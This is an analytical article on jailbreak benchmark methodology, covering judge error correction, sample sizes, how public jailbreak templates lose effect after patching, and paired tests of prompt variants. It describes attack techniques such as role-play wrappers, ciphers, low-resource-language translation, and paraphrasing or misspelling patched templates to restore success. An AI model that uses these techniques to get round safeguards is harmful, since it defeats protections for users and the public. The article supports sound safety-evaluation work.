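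JailMeter has an advantage in this comparison because its developers also chose the standard for the labels. Other testers may reasonably count partial answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, people labelled a response harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions were incomplete or wouldn't work. Some of the judges' "errors" are therefore disagreements about what to count. The test also contains no plain prompts, so it can't show how much each judge would distort an augmentation gap.

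### An attempt to correct the MLCommons v0.5 gap

In MLCommons v0.5, Goel and colleagues used one judge for plain and attacked prompts so the scores would be comparable. They chose it from five candidates after testing each on 921 items, to which they had applied all their attack techniques. The chosen judge had a "false non-violating rate" of 17.1% and a "false violating rate" of 29.7%.

They don't state what these rates are shares of. Given the other candidates' figures, the only sensible reading is that the first is the share of truly harmful responses that a judge passed, and the second is the share of truly safe responses that it flagged. One candidate had rates of 84.8% and 1.3%, and another had 11.4% and 75.9%. If these were shares of all responses, at least 84.8% of the responses would have to be harmful and at least 75.9% safe, which adds up to more than 100%. If they were shares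 of each judge's verdicts, the figures would also contradict each other, because the first candidate's would require at least 84.8% of the responses to be harmful and the second's at most 24.1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction for such errors, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It solves the equation for the measured rate to find the true one:

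true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*) = (measured rate − 0.297) / 0.532

Goel and colleagues didn't publish corrected rates, but their figures are enough to try the calculation. The formula changes the measured harmful-compliance rate from 39.9% to about 19% under attack, and from 20.1% to −18% on plain prompts.

A negative rate is impossible, so the judge can't have had the same error rates on the plain prompts. If it had wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses there, it would have flagged at least 29.7% of all plain responses, even if none were harmful, but it flagged only 20.1%. Either the judge wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses on plain prompts, or the 921 items were unlike the benchmark's own responses, in which case the corrected figure of 19% is also unreliable.

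The size of the true gap depends heavily on the missing error rates. The table below uses the 19% figure, assuming that it is correct and that the judge missed 17.1% of harmful answers on plain prompts too.

| Safe plain responses wrongly flagged | Corrected plain rate | Corrected augmentation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.3% | −5.0 |
| 5% | 19.4% | −0.2 |
| 10% | 13.9% | +5.4 |
| 15% | 7.5% | +11.7 |
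| 20% | 0.2% | +19.1 |

The true gap could be close to the published 19.8 points, much smaller, or even reversed. The benchmark's image test used a judge with the same underlying model but different instructions. On unmodified prompts, that judge missed 5.5% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 9.0% of safe ones. If those rates held for the text benchmark, its corrected gap would be about 6 points. But the image test was an easier task, with narrowly worded questions, so its error rates may not apply to text.

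The false alarms may also have hidden reversals in individual models. A model that gave no harmful answers under attack would still have a measured safe rate of 70.3% if the judge flagged its responses at the average rate. That is below the average plain score of 79.9%, so a model with a typical plain score would have appeared to get worse under attack even if every attack had failed. A model that refused bluntly would probably have caused fewer false alarms. Even so, the judge may partly explain why none of the 39 text models did better under attack.

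Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't accurate enough for a full release. They preferred false alarms to missed harmful answers, which is sensible for a safety test but doesn't help measure the gap between plain and augmented prompts.

Even the 19% figure is sensitive to the judge's estimated error rates. If the judge wrongly flagged 26% of safe responses under attack instead of 29.7%, the corrected rate would be 24%, and at 33% it would be 14%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) attributes this instability to the formula's denominator, 1 − *m* − *f*, which measures the judge's quality and ranges from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect judge. When the denominator is small, dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates.

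Fiedler also tested using one set of error rates to correct two different models' scores. On biology exam questions, the judges scored one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and the shared correction placed the better model below the worse one with high confidence. The same algebra applies to plain and augmented prompts. To correct an augmentation gap, testers need human labels for a sample of responses to each kind of prompt, to estimate the judge's error rates for each kind separately.

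### Grader errors in OpenAI's test of Claude

Grading errors changed the interpretation of a test in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and its own models on 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations. The automatic grader scored both Claude models slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's staff then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the difference between the Claude models and OpenAI's two reasoning models. The errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. OpenAI didn't publish corrected scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. Its conclusion is more credible, though, because it favoured a competitor. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly easier to jailbreak, even though the grader also misjudged some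 of their responses.

The grader tended to mark a response as a failure when the model redirected the user without refusing outright. In one example, a landlord wanted to turn away elderly people, disabled people and families with babies without admitting it. The wrapper banned apologies and many of the words models use to refuse. Sonnet 4 said it wouldn't give advice on discrimination, and the grader counted this as resistance. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained the landlord's duties under fair housing law, but the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak.

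The wrapper may have contributed to this error. A model that can't use its normal refusal phrases is more likely to decline indirectly, and the grader was worse at recognising indirect refusals. If the same model refuses the plain request in its usual words, the grader will score that response correctly. The augmented prompts will then look harder than they are, which can hide a reversal.

OpenAI's main measure probably made the problem worse. It averages the scores for the worst 10% of jailbreak attempts, as ranked by the automatic grader. Safe responses that the grader wrongly marks as harmful are likely to end up in that 10%, so these errors can affect the result far more than they would affect an average over all attempts.

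A better grader can't settle every disagreement. Asked which tactics had been most effective for promoting racism in the past, Opus 4 listed segregation laws, propaganda and similar examples. OpenAI counted this as a failure, although much of the answer could appear in a school history book. The small judges in Bin Safi's experiment tended to label answers to past-tense requests as evasions. Whether rewriting in the past tense makes a test harder can therefore depend on how the tester scores historical answers.

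### Small differences near 100%

Attack success rates have sampling error even when the judge is perfect, and many safety papers ignore it. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo et al., 2025) reviewed 40 safety evaluation papers and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse attack success rates more deeply.

The table below gives 95% confidence intervals for a measured safe rate of 99%, calculated with the Wilson method, which works well for rates close to 100%.

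| Prompts | Harmful answers | 95% interval for the safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 97.10% to 99.66% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 98.17% to 99.46% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 98.68% to 99.24% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 98.85% to 99.13% |
| 70,000 | 700 | 98.92% to 99.07% |

With 300 prompts, a measured rate of 99% is compatible with true failure rates anywhere between about 1 in 300 and 1 in 34.

Comparing two sets takes more prompts, because both rates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts needed in each set is roughly

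*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true safe rates. If the plain rate is 99.0%, detecting an augmented rate of 99.5% takes about 4,700 prompts in each set. Detecting 99.1% takes about 148,000. For differences in the usual direction, the numbers are about 7,700 for a fall to 98.5% and 163,000 for a fall to 98.9%. A reversal as small as the 0.07 points in the first set of Claude Opus 4.6 results would need about 270,000 prompts in each set.

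A difference of a given size is easier to detect when safe rates are high. Telling 90.5% from 90.0% would take about 55,000 prompts in each set, compared with 4,700 for 99.5% and 99.0%. Reversals near 100% are difficult to detect because they can only be small.

These calculations assume that every response provides independent evidence, which isn't true when many prompts share a seed. OpenAI's 60 questions in 20 variations make 1,200 prompts, but a model that handles one variation badly is more likely to fail on the others. With *k* variations per seed and a correlation of *r* between their results, the effective number of prompts is

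*n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If the correlation were 0.2 (an invented figure), the 1,200 prompts would provide only as much information as 250 independent ones. However, testing the same seeds in both plain and augmented form usually takes fewer prompts than comparing separate sets.

Very small judge errors also matter when safe rates are near 100%. Suppose that a model's true safe rate is 99.0% on both sets and that the judge catches every harmful answer. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses to plain prompts and 0.2% of those to augmented prompts, the measured rates are 98.5% and 98.8%. With 70,000 prompts in each set, this false reversal of 0.3 points would be highly statistically significant, and adding more prompts would only increase its significance.

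Ruling out such small errors takes a lot of human labelling. Even if reviewers check *n* safe responses and the judge flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that this rate is below 0.1% for both kinds of prompt, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 safe responses to plain prompts and another 3,000 to augmented ones.

### Significant differences between unlike quantities

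A significance test can only show that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two further conditions for comparing attack success rates: the underlying quantities must be worth comparing, and each measured rate must be a valid estimate of its quantity. Its example is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. With enough patients, the difference could be significant even if the new treatment did nothing, because fewer people die in two years than in three.

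A larger sample wouldn't correct for unmatched sets of prompts. If the plain set includes a subject that the model handles badly and the augmented set leaves it out, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview, a significant difference may reflect the subject alone. A larger sample also wouldn't fix the possible change of denominator in Grok 4.1's jailbreak figures.

The number of attempts can also differ. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the chance that a single attempt succeeds from success rates based on the best of several attempts. Suppose that a plain prompt draws a harmful answer 2% of the time and an augmented prompt 5% of the time. If the tester sends each plain prompt ten times and counts any harmful answer as a success, the plain rate becomes

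1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

assuming that the attempts are independent. If each augmented prompt gets only one attempt, its rate stays at 5%. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the apparent reversal of 13 points would be far too large to blame on chance, yet an augmented prompt would still be two and a half times as likely as a plain one to draw a harmful answer on any single attempt.

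## How a fixed set of attacks ages

Developers keep updating the models that a static attack set tests. A gap between augmented and plain prompts found on one version of a model can therefore shrink or reverse on the next, even if the testers keep the same seeds, judge and number of attempts.

### Public templates on three versions of GPT-3.5

The clearest example is *Do Anything Now*, for which Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and various websites over about a year. They grouped prompts with similar wording and took five templates from each of the 11 largest groups. They put 390 questions, on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, into each of these 55 templates, and also asked the questions without a template. They drew another 129 templates at random from the smaller groups. They ran the whole test on three versions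 of GPT-3.5 released at different times.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, popular templates | Gap (points) | Harmful answers, less common templates | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | +27.5 | 64.4% | +23.4 |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | +25.8 | 61.4% | +20.1 |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | −31.3 | 16.2% | −25.4 |

The success rate of plain prompts hardly changed in eight months, but between June and November the rate fell by 85% for popular templates and by 74% for less common ones. The resulting 31.3-point reversal is about six times the apparent 5-point reversal on Grok 4.1.

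Patching is almost certainly why some of the templates stopped working. Shen and colleagues put harmless questions into those templates, such as the sum of 1 and 1, and the November version of GPT-3.5 refused those too. That version showed both a clear reversal on harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones in the same wrapper, a combination that never appeared in the results for recent Claude models. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, possibly further training or a separate filter. The popular templates lost more of their effect than the obscure ones, which also fits a developer patching what it sees most often. Three of the less common templates still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

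The safeguard depended heavily on the templates' exact wording. When the researchers paraphrased the popular templates or added spelling mistakes, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method. That was still 3 to 15 points below the 41.6% rate for plain questions. The best single template's success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, about twice the plain rate. An attack set can therefore be easier than plain requests on average and still contain a prompt that is much harder, or that becomes much harder with a few typos.

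Many of the questions were not very dangerous, which left a lot of room for templates to draw fewer harmful answers than the plain questions did. In March, four subjects (political lobbying, financial advice, legal opinions and pornography) accounted for 62% of the harmful answers to plain questions. Plain questions about fraud drew a harmful answer only 0.7% of the time, so a template could hardly lower the rate on that subject.

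On some subjects, plain questions drew more harmful answers than the average template even before any patch. In the main test of six models, this happened in 21 of 78 combinations of model and subject, including political lobbying on five of the six models. Shen and colleagues read the responses and mostly blame badly designed templates. In one case, the model wrote campaign emails when asked plainly, but when the template gave it a character with a single unrelated purpose, it stayed in character and declined.

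### The same templates in HarmBench

Clearly harmful requests produced a similar result. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 text models with direct requests and a range of attacks, including human-written templates from the collection that Shen and colleagues had begun. The table shows the eight commercial models. The first three columns of figures cover all the requests in the benchmark's test portion. The last column covers the benchmark's full list except for requests about copyrighted text and "contextual" requests, which concern more specific tasks.

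| Model | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, templates | Gap (points) | Gap on standard requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 22.2% | 24.7% | +2.5 | +9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 33.8% | 3.1% | −30.7 | −32.3 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 20.9% | 12.1% | −8.8 | −6.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 9.7% | 2.6% | −7.1 | −5.5 |
| Claude 1 | 5.6% | 2.8% | −2.8 | −0.1 |
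| Claude 2 | 1.9% | 0.2% | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.9% | 0.2% | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 19.4% | 12.1% | −7.3 | −0.4 |

The reversal on the November version of GPT-3.5 is almost the same size as the one Shen and colleagues found, although the requests and the judge were different. It can't be a by-product of questions about legal advice.

Seven of the eight commercial models gave fewer harmful answers with the templates than without them, compared with 6 of the 21 open-weight models. We would expect this from patching, since people wrote most of these templates for ChatGPT and OpenAI had a reason to respond to them. The evidence for patching is weaker for Claude and Gemini. Their drops in harmful answers nearly vanish on standard requests, so they came mainly from the contextual and copyright requests. A copyright attack succeeds only if the model reproduces the protected text, and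 role-play may make it worse at doing so. Anthropic and Google also ran filters that the testers couldn't switch off.

A model's age alone doesn't determine whether its gap has reversed either. OpenAI released the June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, yet only GPT-4's gap had reversed. In the test by Shen and colleagues, the March version of GPT-4 had a gap of +24.3 points. That result can't be combined with those from the other benchmark to infer that OpenAI patched GPT-4 in the spring and GPT-3.5 in the autumn, because the two benchmarks give gaps of +25.8 and +2.5 points for the same June version of GPT-3.5.

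*HarmBench* also contains a reversal that age can't explain. Its persuasion attack, in which a language model rewrites the request with a justification, drew fewer harmful answers than the plain requests on 20 of the 29 models. The average rates were 16.7% for the attack and 25.5% for the plain requests. Mazeika and colleagues generated these prompts for the benchmark, so no tested model could have trained on them. They also replaced the original rewriting model, which wasn't public, with a general-purpose one. The most likely explanation is that the rewrites were poor from the start.

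### Attacks that keep working

A patch can be very effective against one kind of attack and nearly useless against another. Mazeika and colleagues built a model, R2D2, by adversarial training, which means training it on attacks. Strings of optimised text that work on other models never succeeded against R2D2, while plain requests drew harmful answers 15.0% of the time. An attacking model that kept rewriting its requests in response to R2D2 succeeded 61.9% of the time. A benchmark made only of optimised strings would have shown attacks succeeding 15 points less often than plain requests, the reverse of the usual result, while one made only of adaptive rewrites would have shown them succeeding 47 points more often.

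Adaptive attacks have an advantage because the attacker makes new prompts for each model, but static sets also differ in how well they last. For one of the static sets in *HarmBench*, an attacking model wrote each prompt individually, using GPT-4 as the target. On the November version of GPT-3.5, these prompts succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 33.8% for plain requests and 3.1% for the human templates. On GPT-4 Turbo, they succeeded 57.7% of the time, compared with 9.7% for plain requests. A developer has to recognise only a limited number of wrappers to catch templates, but individually written prompts have no wrapper in common.

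Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested attacks under eight defences in *JailbreakRadar* and reached a compatible conclusion. Heuristic-based attacks, which typically build their prompts from an existing template, could reach high success rates but were easy for defences to stop. So the attacks that score best at release may be the first to become obsolete.

*JailMeter* tested 11 attacks and the plain requests on four Llama and eight GPT models, ordered by release date. Success rates tended to fall for newer models, most clearly within a family. The paper attributes this to better safety training, which is a reasonable explanation but not the only possible one. Where an attack needed a model to write or optimise its prompts, the study used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o-mini. Prompts fitted to those two models may work less well on others, so a newer model could look safer because it is less like the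 one used to produce the prompts.

The *JailMeter* results also include an exception to the trend. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often against smaller models than against larger ones, because the smaller models couldn't follow the more complicated attacks. The augmented set becomes easier than the plain one only if the success rate of attacks falls faster than that of plain requests. With 60 requests per attack, a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

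Some old attacks may have lost little of their effect. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight published methods on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests. One method is a fixed science-fiction template from 2023. On Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, it drew harmful answers to 25 of the 50 requests, while the plain requests drew none, according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. A second judge, a fine-tuned classifier, counted no successes for the template on any of the three models, so the example holds only if the first judge is right. Still, publishing a template doesn't weaken it unless developers respond, and developers of small open models may have less reason to.

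The choice of judge can make an old attack look either effective or obsolete. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to Vicuna, another of the three models. Measured by a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, the translated requests succeeded 70 points more often than the plain English ones. Measured by a judge that scored answer quality, they succeeded 18 points less often, with 3 successes against 12. In 31 of the 50 responses the researchers reviewed, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Anyone who compares an attack's original success rate with a new measurement has to check that both used the same kind of judge, because a better judge can lower the success rate even if the model hasn't improved.

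### Four processes that move the gap

The gap is *a* − *p*, where *a* is the harmful-compliance rate on augmented prompts and *p* is the rate on plain ones. At least four processes change these rates as models develop, and they don't all move the gap in the same direction.

| Process | Effect on *p* | Effect on *a* | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching of known templates | Little change | Falls | Shrinks and can reverse |
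| Leakage of augmented test prompts into training | Little change | Falls | Shrinks and can reverse |
| Leakage of plain test prompts into training | Falls | Falls less, if at all | Usually grows |
| Better decoding of ciphers and other encodings | Little change | Rises | Grows |
| General improvement in safety | Falls | Falls | Shrinks towards zero |

A patched model detects the wrapper itself as a sign of an attack, so the patch applies to any request inside the wrapper, including requests the developer has never seen.

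Leakage, which is narrower, occurs when the test prompts themselves end up in a model's training data, paired with refusals. The model then does well on those prompts but not necessarily on similar ones. The direction of the effect depends on which prompts leak. Lists of plain requests such as AdvBench have circulated for years, and a model that has learned them will have an unusually low *p*. If its refusals don't carry over to disguised versions, the gap will look larger than it would with fresh requests. A tester can distinguish leakage from patching by putting new requests into the old template. A patched model will still refuse them, while a model that has only memorised the test prompts will refuse less often.

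Better decoding has the opposite effect from patching, so an old set of ciphers can become harder with age.

General improvement can't cause a reversal by itself. If safety training multiplies both rates by the same factor *k*, the new gap is *k*(*a* − *p*), which is smaller but has the same sign. A reversal requires something that acts on the augmented prompts alone. If a patch cuts *a* by a share *c*, the gap reverses when (1 − *c*)*a* < *p*, or

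*c* > 1 − *p* / *a*

When a model is safer on plain requests, a patch has to remove a larger share of the successful augmented attacks before the augmented set becomes the easier one. For GPT-3.5 in June 2023, *p* was 41.3% and *a* was 67.1%, so removing 38% of those successes was enough, and OpenAI's patch removed about 85%. With the averages in MLCommons v0.5, a patch would have to remove about 50%. For the 31 frontier models that Galisai and colleagues tested, with rates of 3.84% and 55.14%, it would have to remove 93%.

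When a benchmark mixes several kinds of attack, these processes can cancel each other out. In this invented example, a tester runs the same plain requests, role-play templates and ciphers on four generations of a model. The figures are harmful-compliance rates, with the gap in brackets.

| Generation | Plain | Role-play templates | Ciphers | Average of both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 60% (+40) | 5% (−15) | 32.5% (+12.5) |
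| Second | 12% | 25% (+13) | 15% (+3) | 20% (+8) |
| Third | 5% | 3% (−2) | 12% (+7) | 7.5% (+2.5) |
| Fourth | 2% | 0.5% (−1.5) | 4% (+2) | 2.25% (+0.25) |

Over the generations, the templates went from hard to easy, while the ciphers started easy and became hard. The average gap nevertheless declines smoothly towards zero, which could be mistaken for steady progress on every kind of attack. By the third generation, only the ciphers make the test harder.

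### From a large gap to a reversal

The role-play column follows the course one might expect of any popular template. The gap between plain and role-play scores starts large, shrinks as developers respond, and reverses once the template has become a reason to refuse. The reversed gap can't be larger than the plain failure rate, so it shrinks as the model improves on plain requests. Eventually both scores are near 100% and differ by less than the tester can measure.

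The data partly support this course. GPT-3.5 went from a large gap to a large reversal, but with no small gap in between. The gap narrowed by less than 2 points from March to June, then moved by 57 points by November. This seems to be the effect of one update, so a set of templates may stay useful for months and then lose its value all at once. Three versions of one model are also weak evidence for a general rule.

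Most of the other evidence compares different models, which differ in much more than age. Recent benchmarks don't isolate the effect of age either, because their contents also changed. Between MLCommons v0.5 and v1.0, the average gap fell from 19.8 to 7.6 points, but the models, seeds and attacks were all different. Anthropic's reversals grew mainly because it changed the plain test, rather than because its attacks aged.

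There is therefore good evidence for the early part of the course for well-known templates on closely managed commercial models. The expected direction is different for ciphers, and results for the science-fiction template suggest that the decline may never happen on small open models.

### Ways to renew the attacks

An old attack set includes prompts that have stopped working, and it also lacks newer ones. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) calls this second weakness a growing "coverage gap". A benchmark's list of attacks is fixed at release, and attacks from later papers and code don't affect the scores until somebody turns them into a test that others can run. Attackers outside research adapt as well. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November, the months in which OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. A model can therefore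 show a reversal on the frozen set while the prompts people are currently sharing still work on it.

One remedy is to keep the test prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. This protects against leakage but only partly against patching. The input filter that Peng and colleagues trained stopped known attacks even when the harmful requests inside were new, so hiding the seeds does little if the wrappers are public. Testing also weakens secrecy, because sending prompts to a company's model reveals them to the company.

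In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) suspect that a model can gain from familiarity with a benchmark's format even if it has never met the individual questions. They write about benchmarks for AI agents that do security work, where leakage inflates capability scores, but the argument also applies to refusals. If they are right, new prompts in the old style will already have lost some of their difficulty. They also recommend adding canaries, unique strings that should appear nowhere else, to benchmark files. If a model can reproduce one, its developer has probably trained on the file that contained it. However, a canary detects only copying of the file, so it misses cases where someone extracts the prompts without the string.

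Another option is to replace the attacks on a schedule. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, which updates its basket of goods as people's purchases change. They also point to fuzzing competitions, in which programs hunt for software bugs and the organisers set new challenges every few months. A jailbreak benchmark could similarly drop templates that no longer circulate and add ones that have started to.

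Replacement by hand is slow and expensive, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also consider having AI systems generate the new tasks. They see a risk of circularity. If the generating model and the tested model have similar training, they may have the same blind spots, and the benchmark will drift towards whatever that training covers. They suggest using a variety of models to limit this. Selection can also bias a generated attack set. If its makers keep only the prompts that succeed against certain models, those models will look worse than others on the finished set, partly because the makers selected for those models' failures.

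### The cost in comparability

According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, data sets for testing intrusion detection, the automatic recognition of attacks on computer networks, became obsolete within two years of release but stayed in wide use for more than a decade. (They date the data to the early 1990s, but the analysis they cite, from 2009, is of KDD Cup 99, which is named after a 1999 competition.) A shared data set lets researchers compare each new result with all the old ones, and the comparison remains precise even after the attacks in the data have become irrelevant.

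Renewing the attacks gives up some of that precision. If a model scores 95% on last year's attacks and its successor scores 93% on this year's, the successor may be less safe or the new attacks may be better. Published attack success rates are a poor guide to which explanation is right. *Jailbreak Foundry* cites reported rates of 82.2% for one attack and 88.0% for another, but the first comes from AdvBench requests sent to GPT-4 and the second from JailbreakBench requests sent to GPT-4o.

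Small changes in procedure can affect results as much as new prompts. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites requests beat the science-fiction template by 32 points on Vicuna. When they allowed the template five responses instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the template won by 50 points on the same model and requests. A benchmark that replaces its attacks therefore has to keep the number of attempts fixed, or its trend line will partly reflect changes in that number.

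Price statisticians deal with a new basket by pricing the old and new baskets in the same period and linking the two series. A benchmark can do the same by running one model on both versions of the test:

linked score = new score + (link model's old score − link model's new score)

Linking can be tried on the Claude results. Opus 4.6 scored 99.11% on Anthropic's older plain test in English and 98.37% on the revised one, a loss of 0.74 points. Mythos Preview scored 97.64% on the revised test, so linking adds 0.74 points and puts it at 98.38% on the old scale. But Mythos Preview had particular trouble with the new category on illegal substances, and it probably scored about 99.15% on the other categories. The linked figure is therefore too low by roughly 0.8 points, more than the whole adjustment. Linking assumes that the revision made the test harder by the same amount for every model, which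 is seldom true when a new subject or attack is added. Using several link models would at least show how much the effect varies.

The augmentation gap is somewhat easier to compare across revisions of a test set than a score alone, because it is measured against the plain rate. If testers keep the seeds and replace only the wrappers, a given model's plain rate should stay the same, so any change in its gap comes from the new wrappers. Fixed seeds eventually leak, though, so testers need to replace them too, preferably in a different round from the wrappers.

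Abdelnabi and colleagues favour a hybrid, with a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and a changing set for current threats. For jailbreaks, the stable set would include old templates even after they had stopped working, because a sudden rise in their success rate would show that a new model had lost an old protection. The changing set would be used to estimate how well the model resists attack today. The two scores would have to stay separate, since averaging them would let dozens of templates that no longer work hide a few that do.

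## How to test whether a variant is harder

For a given model, an augmented prompt is harder than its seed if it is more likely to draw the harmful answer that the seed asked for. Drift, unreadable ciphers, judge errors and unmatched subjects can all change the averages, so comparing two averages isn't enough to show that the augmented prompts are harder. Each check below rules out one or two of these explanations.

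| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Pair every variant with its seed | Different subjects, or more dangerous requests, in one of the sets |
| 2. Send the same text to every model | Differences between models that come from different prompts |
| 3. Confirm that each variant still asks for what its seed asked for | Drift |
| 4. Put harmless questions in the same wrapper | Failed comprehension, and refusals triggered by the wrapper |
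| 5. Compare the judge with human labels, separately for plain and augmented prompts | Scoring errors that differ between the two |
| 6. Send the same prompts several times | Chance variation between runs |
| 7. Test models that played no part in building the set | Prompts fitted to one model's weaknesses |
| 8. Repeat the test on new releases | Results that patches or better decoding have made out of date |

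Testers can complete the first three checks before they send anything to the tested models. Adaptive attacks can't pass the second one, because the attacker writes different prompts for each model. Their results show how well the attacker did against each model, but not whether any particular prompt is hard.

The fourth check works best with questions that have known answers. In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues suggest reading jailbreak scores alongside general capability scores, which would expose a model that refuses everything. But ordinary capability tests contain no jailbreak wrappers, so a model that refuses only wrapped prompts would still score well on them.

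### A study of 370 requests in five forms

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these checks in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They made four variants of each of 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench: a paraphrase produced by machine-translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question.

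Every model received the same 1,850 prompts. Some earlier studies used the tested model to rewrite the prompts, so a refusal could simply mean that the model wouldn't rewrite the request. The variants are mild compared with most jailbreaks, since none includes instructions to play a character or ignore the model's rules.

These are the harmful-compliance rates:

| Model | Plain | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect question |
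|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

Of the 20 comparisons with the plain form, 11 were reversals, seven went in the expected direction and two showed no difference. Only six were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and five of those were reversals. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini gave more harmful answers in Chinese.

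The reversals didn't all have the same cause. DeepSeek-V3's refusal rate rose from 77.3% on plain requests to 85.7% on indirect questions, which accounts for most of its improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused indirect questions less often than plain requests (61.6% against 71.4%), yet its harmful-compliance rate halved, so its harmless answers must have risen from about 14% to 31% of responses.

A limit on response length might explain some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues cut off every response at 256 tokens, and they acknowledge that this could hide harmful material late in an answer. If Gemini tends to begin its answers to indirect questions with a long introduction, the limit would hide more harmful material in those answers than in its answers to plain requests. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

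### McNemar's test

When every variant has a seed, testers can count how many requests changed from safe to harmful and how many changed the other way. The next table gives these counts for GPT-4o-mini and the Chinese translations. Zhou and colleagues report the 24 and the 2, and the other figures follow from the rates above.

| | Safe in Chinese | Harmful in Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in plain English | 318 | 24 | 342 |
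| Harmful in plain English | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 320 | 50 | 370 |

For 344 of the requests, the result was the same in both languages, so they give no indication of which form is harder. McNemar's test ignores them and uses only the 26 that changed. If translation made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 2 is then

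*p* = 2 × (1 + 26 + 325) / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.00001

where 1, 26 and 325 are the numbers of ways in which none, one or two of the 26 changes could go in the less common direction. The factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split the other way.

A standard comparison of 28 harmful answers with 50 ignores the pairing and gives a p-value of about 0.008. That is not significant after correcting for 20 tests, so without the pairing this result would have looked like possible noise.

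The same two counts also give the augmentation gap:

gap = (newly harmful − newly safe) / number of seeds = (24 − 2) / 370 ≈ +5.9 points

DeepSeek-V3 gave 70 harmful answers to the plain requests and 25 to the indirect questions. Four of the 25 were new failures, on requests the model had handled safely in plain form. The other 21 were harmful in both forms, so 49 of the original 70 had become safe. The gap is (4 − 49) / 370, or about −12.2 points, the largest reversal in the study.

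A non-significant result doesn't show that a variant is as easy as its seed. In half of the 20 comparisons, 26 or fewer requests changed. With 26 changes, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true split is about 78 to 22 or more uneven. Detecting a 60 to 40 split would take about 190 changes, or about 2,800 seeds at the same rate of change.

### New failures behind an easier average

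All four variants drew fewer harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro than the plain requests did. Yet 48 of the 370 requests (13.0%) got a safe answer in plain form and a harmful answer in at least one variant. A tester who discarded the variants for being easier on average would have missed all 48. Across the five models, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests produced these new failures.

The average failure rate can fall while the total number of requests that fail in at least one form grows, because a model may give harmful answers to one group of requests in the plain version and to a different group in the Chinese version.

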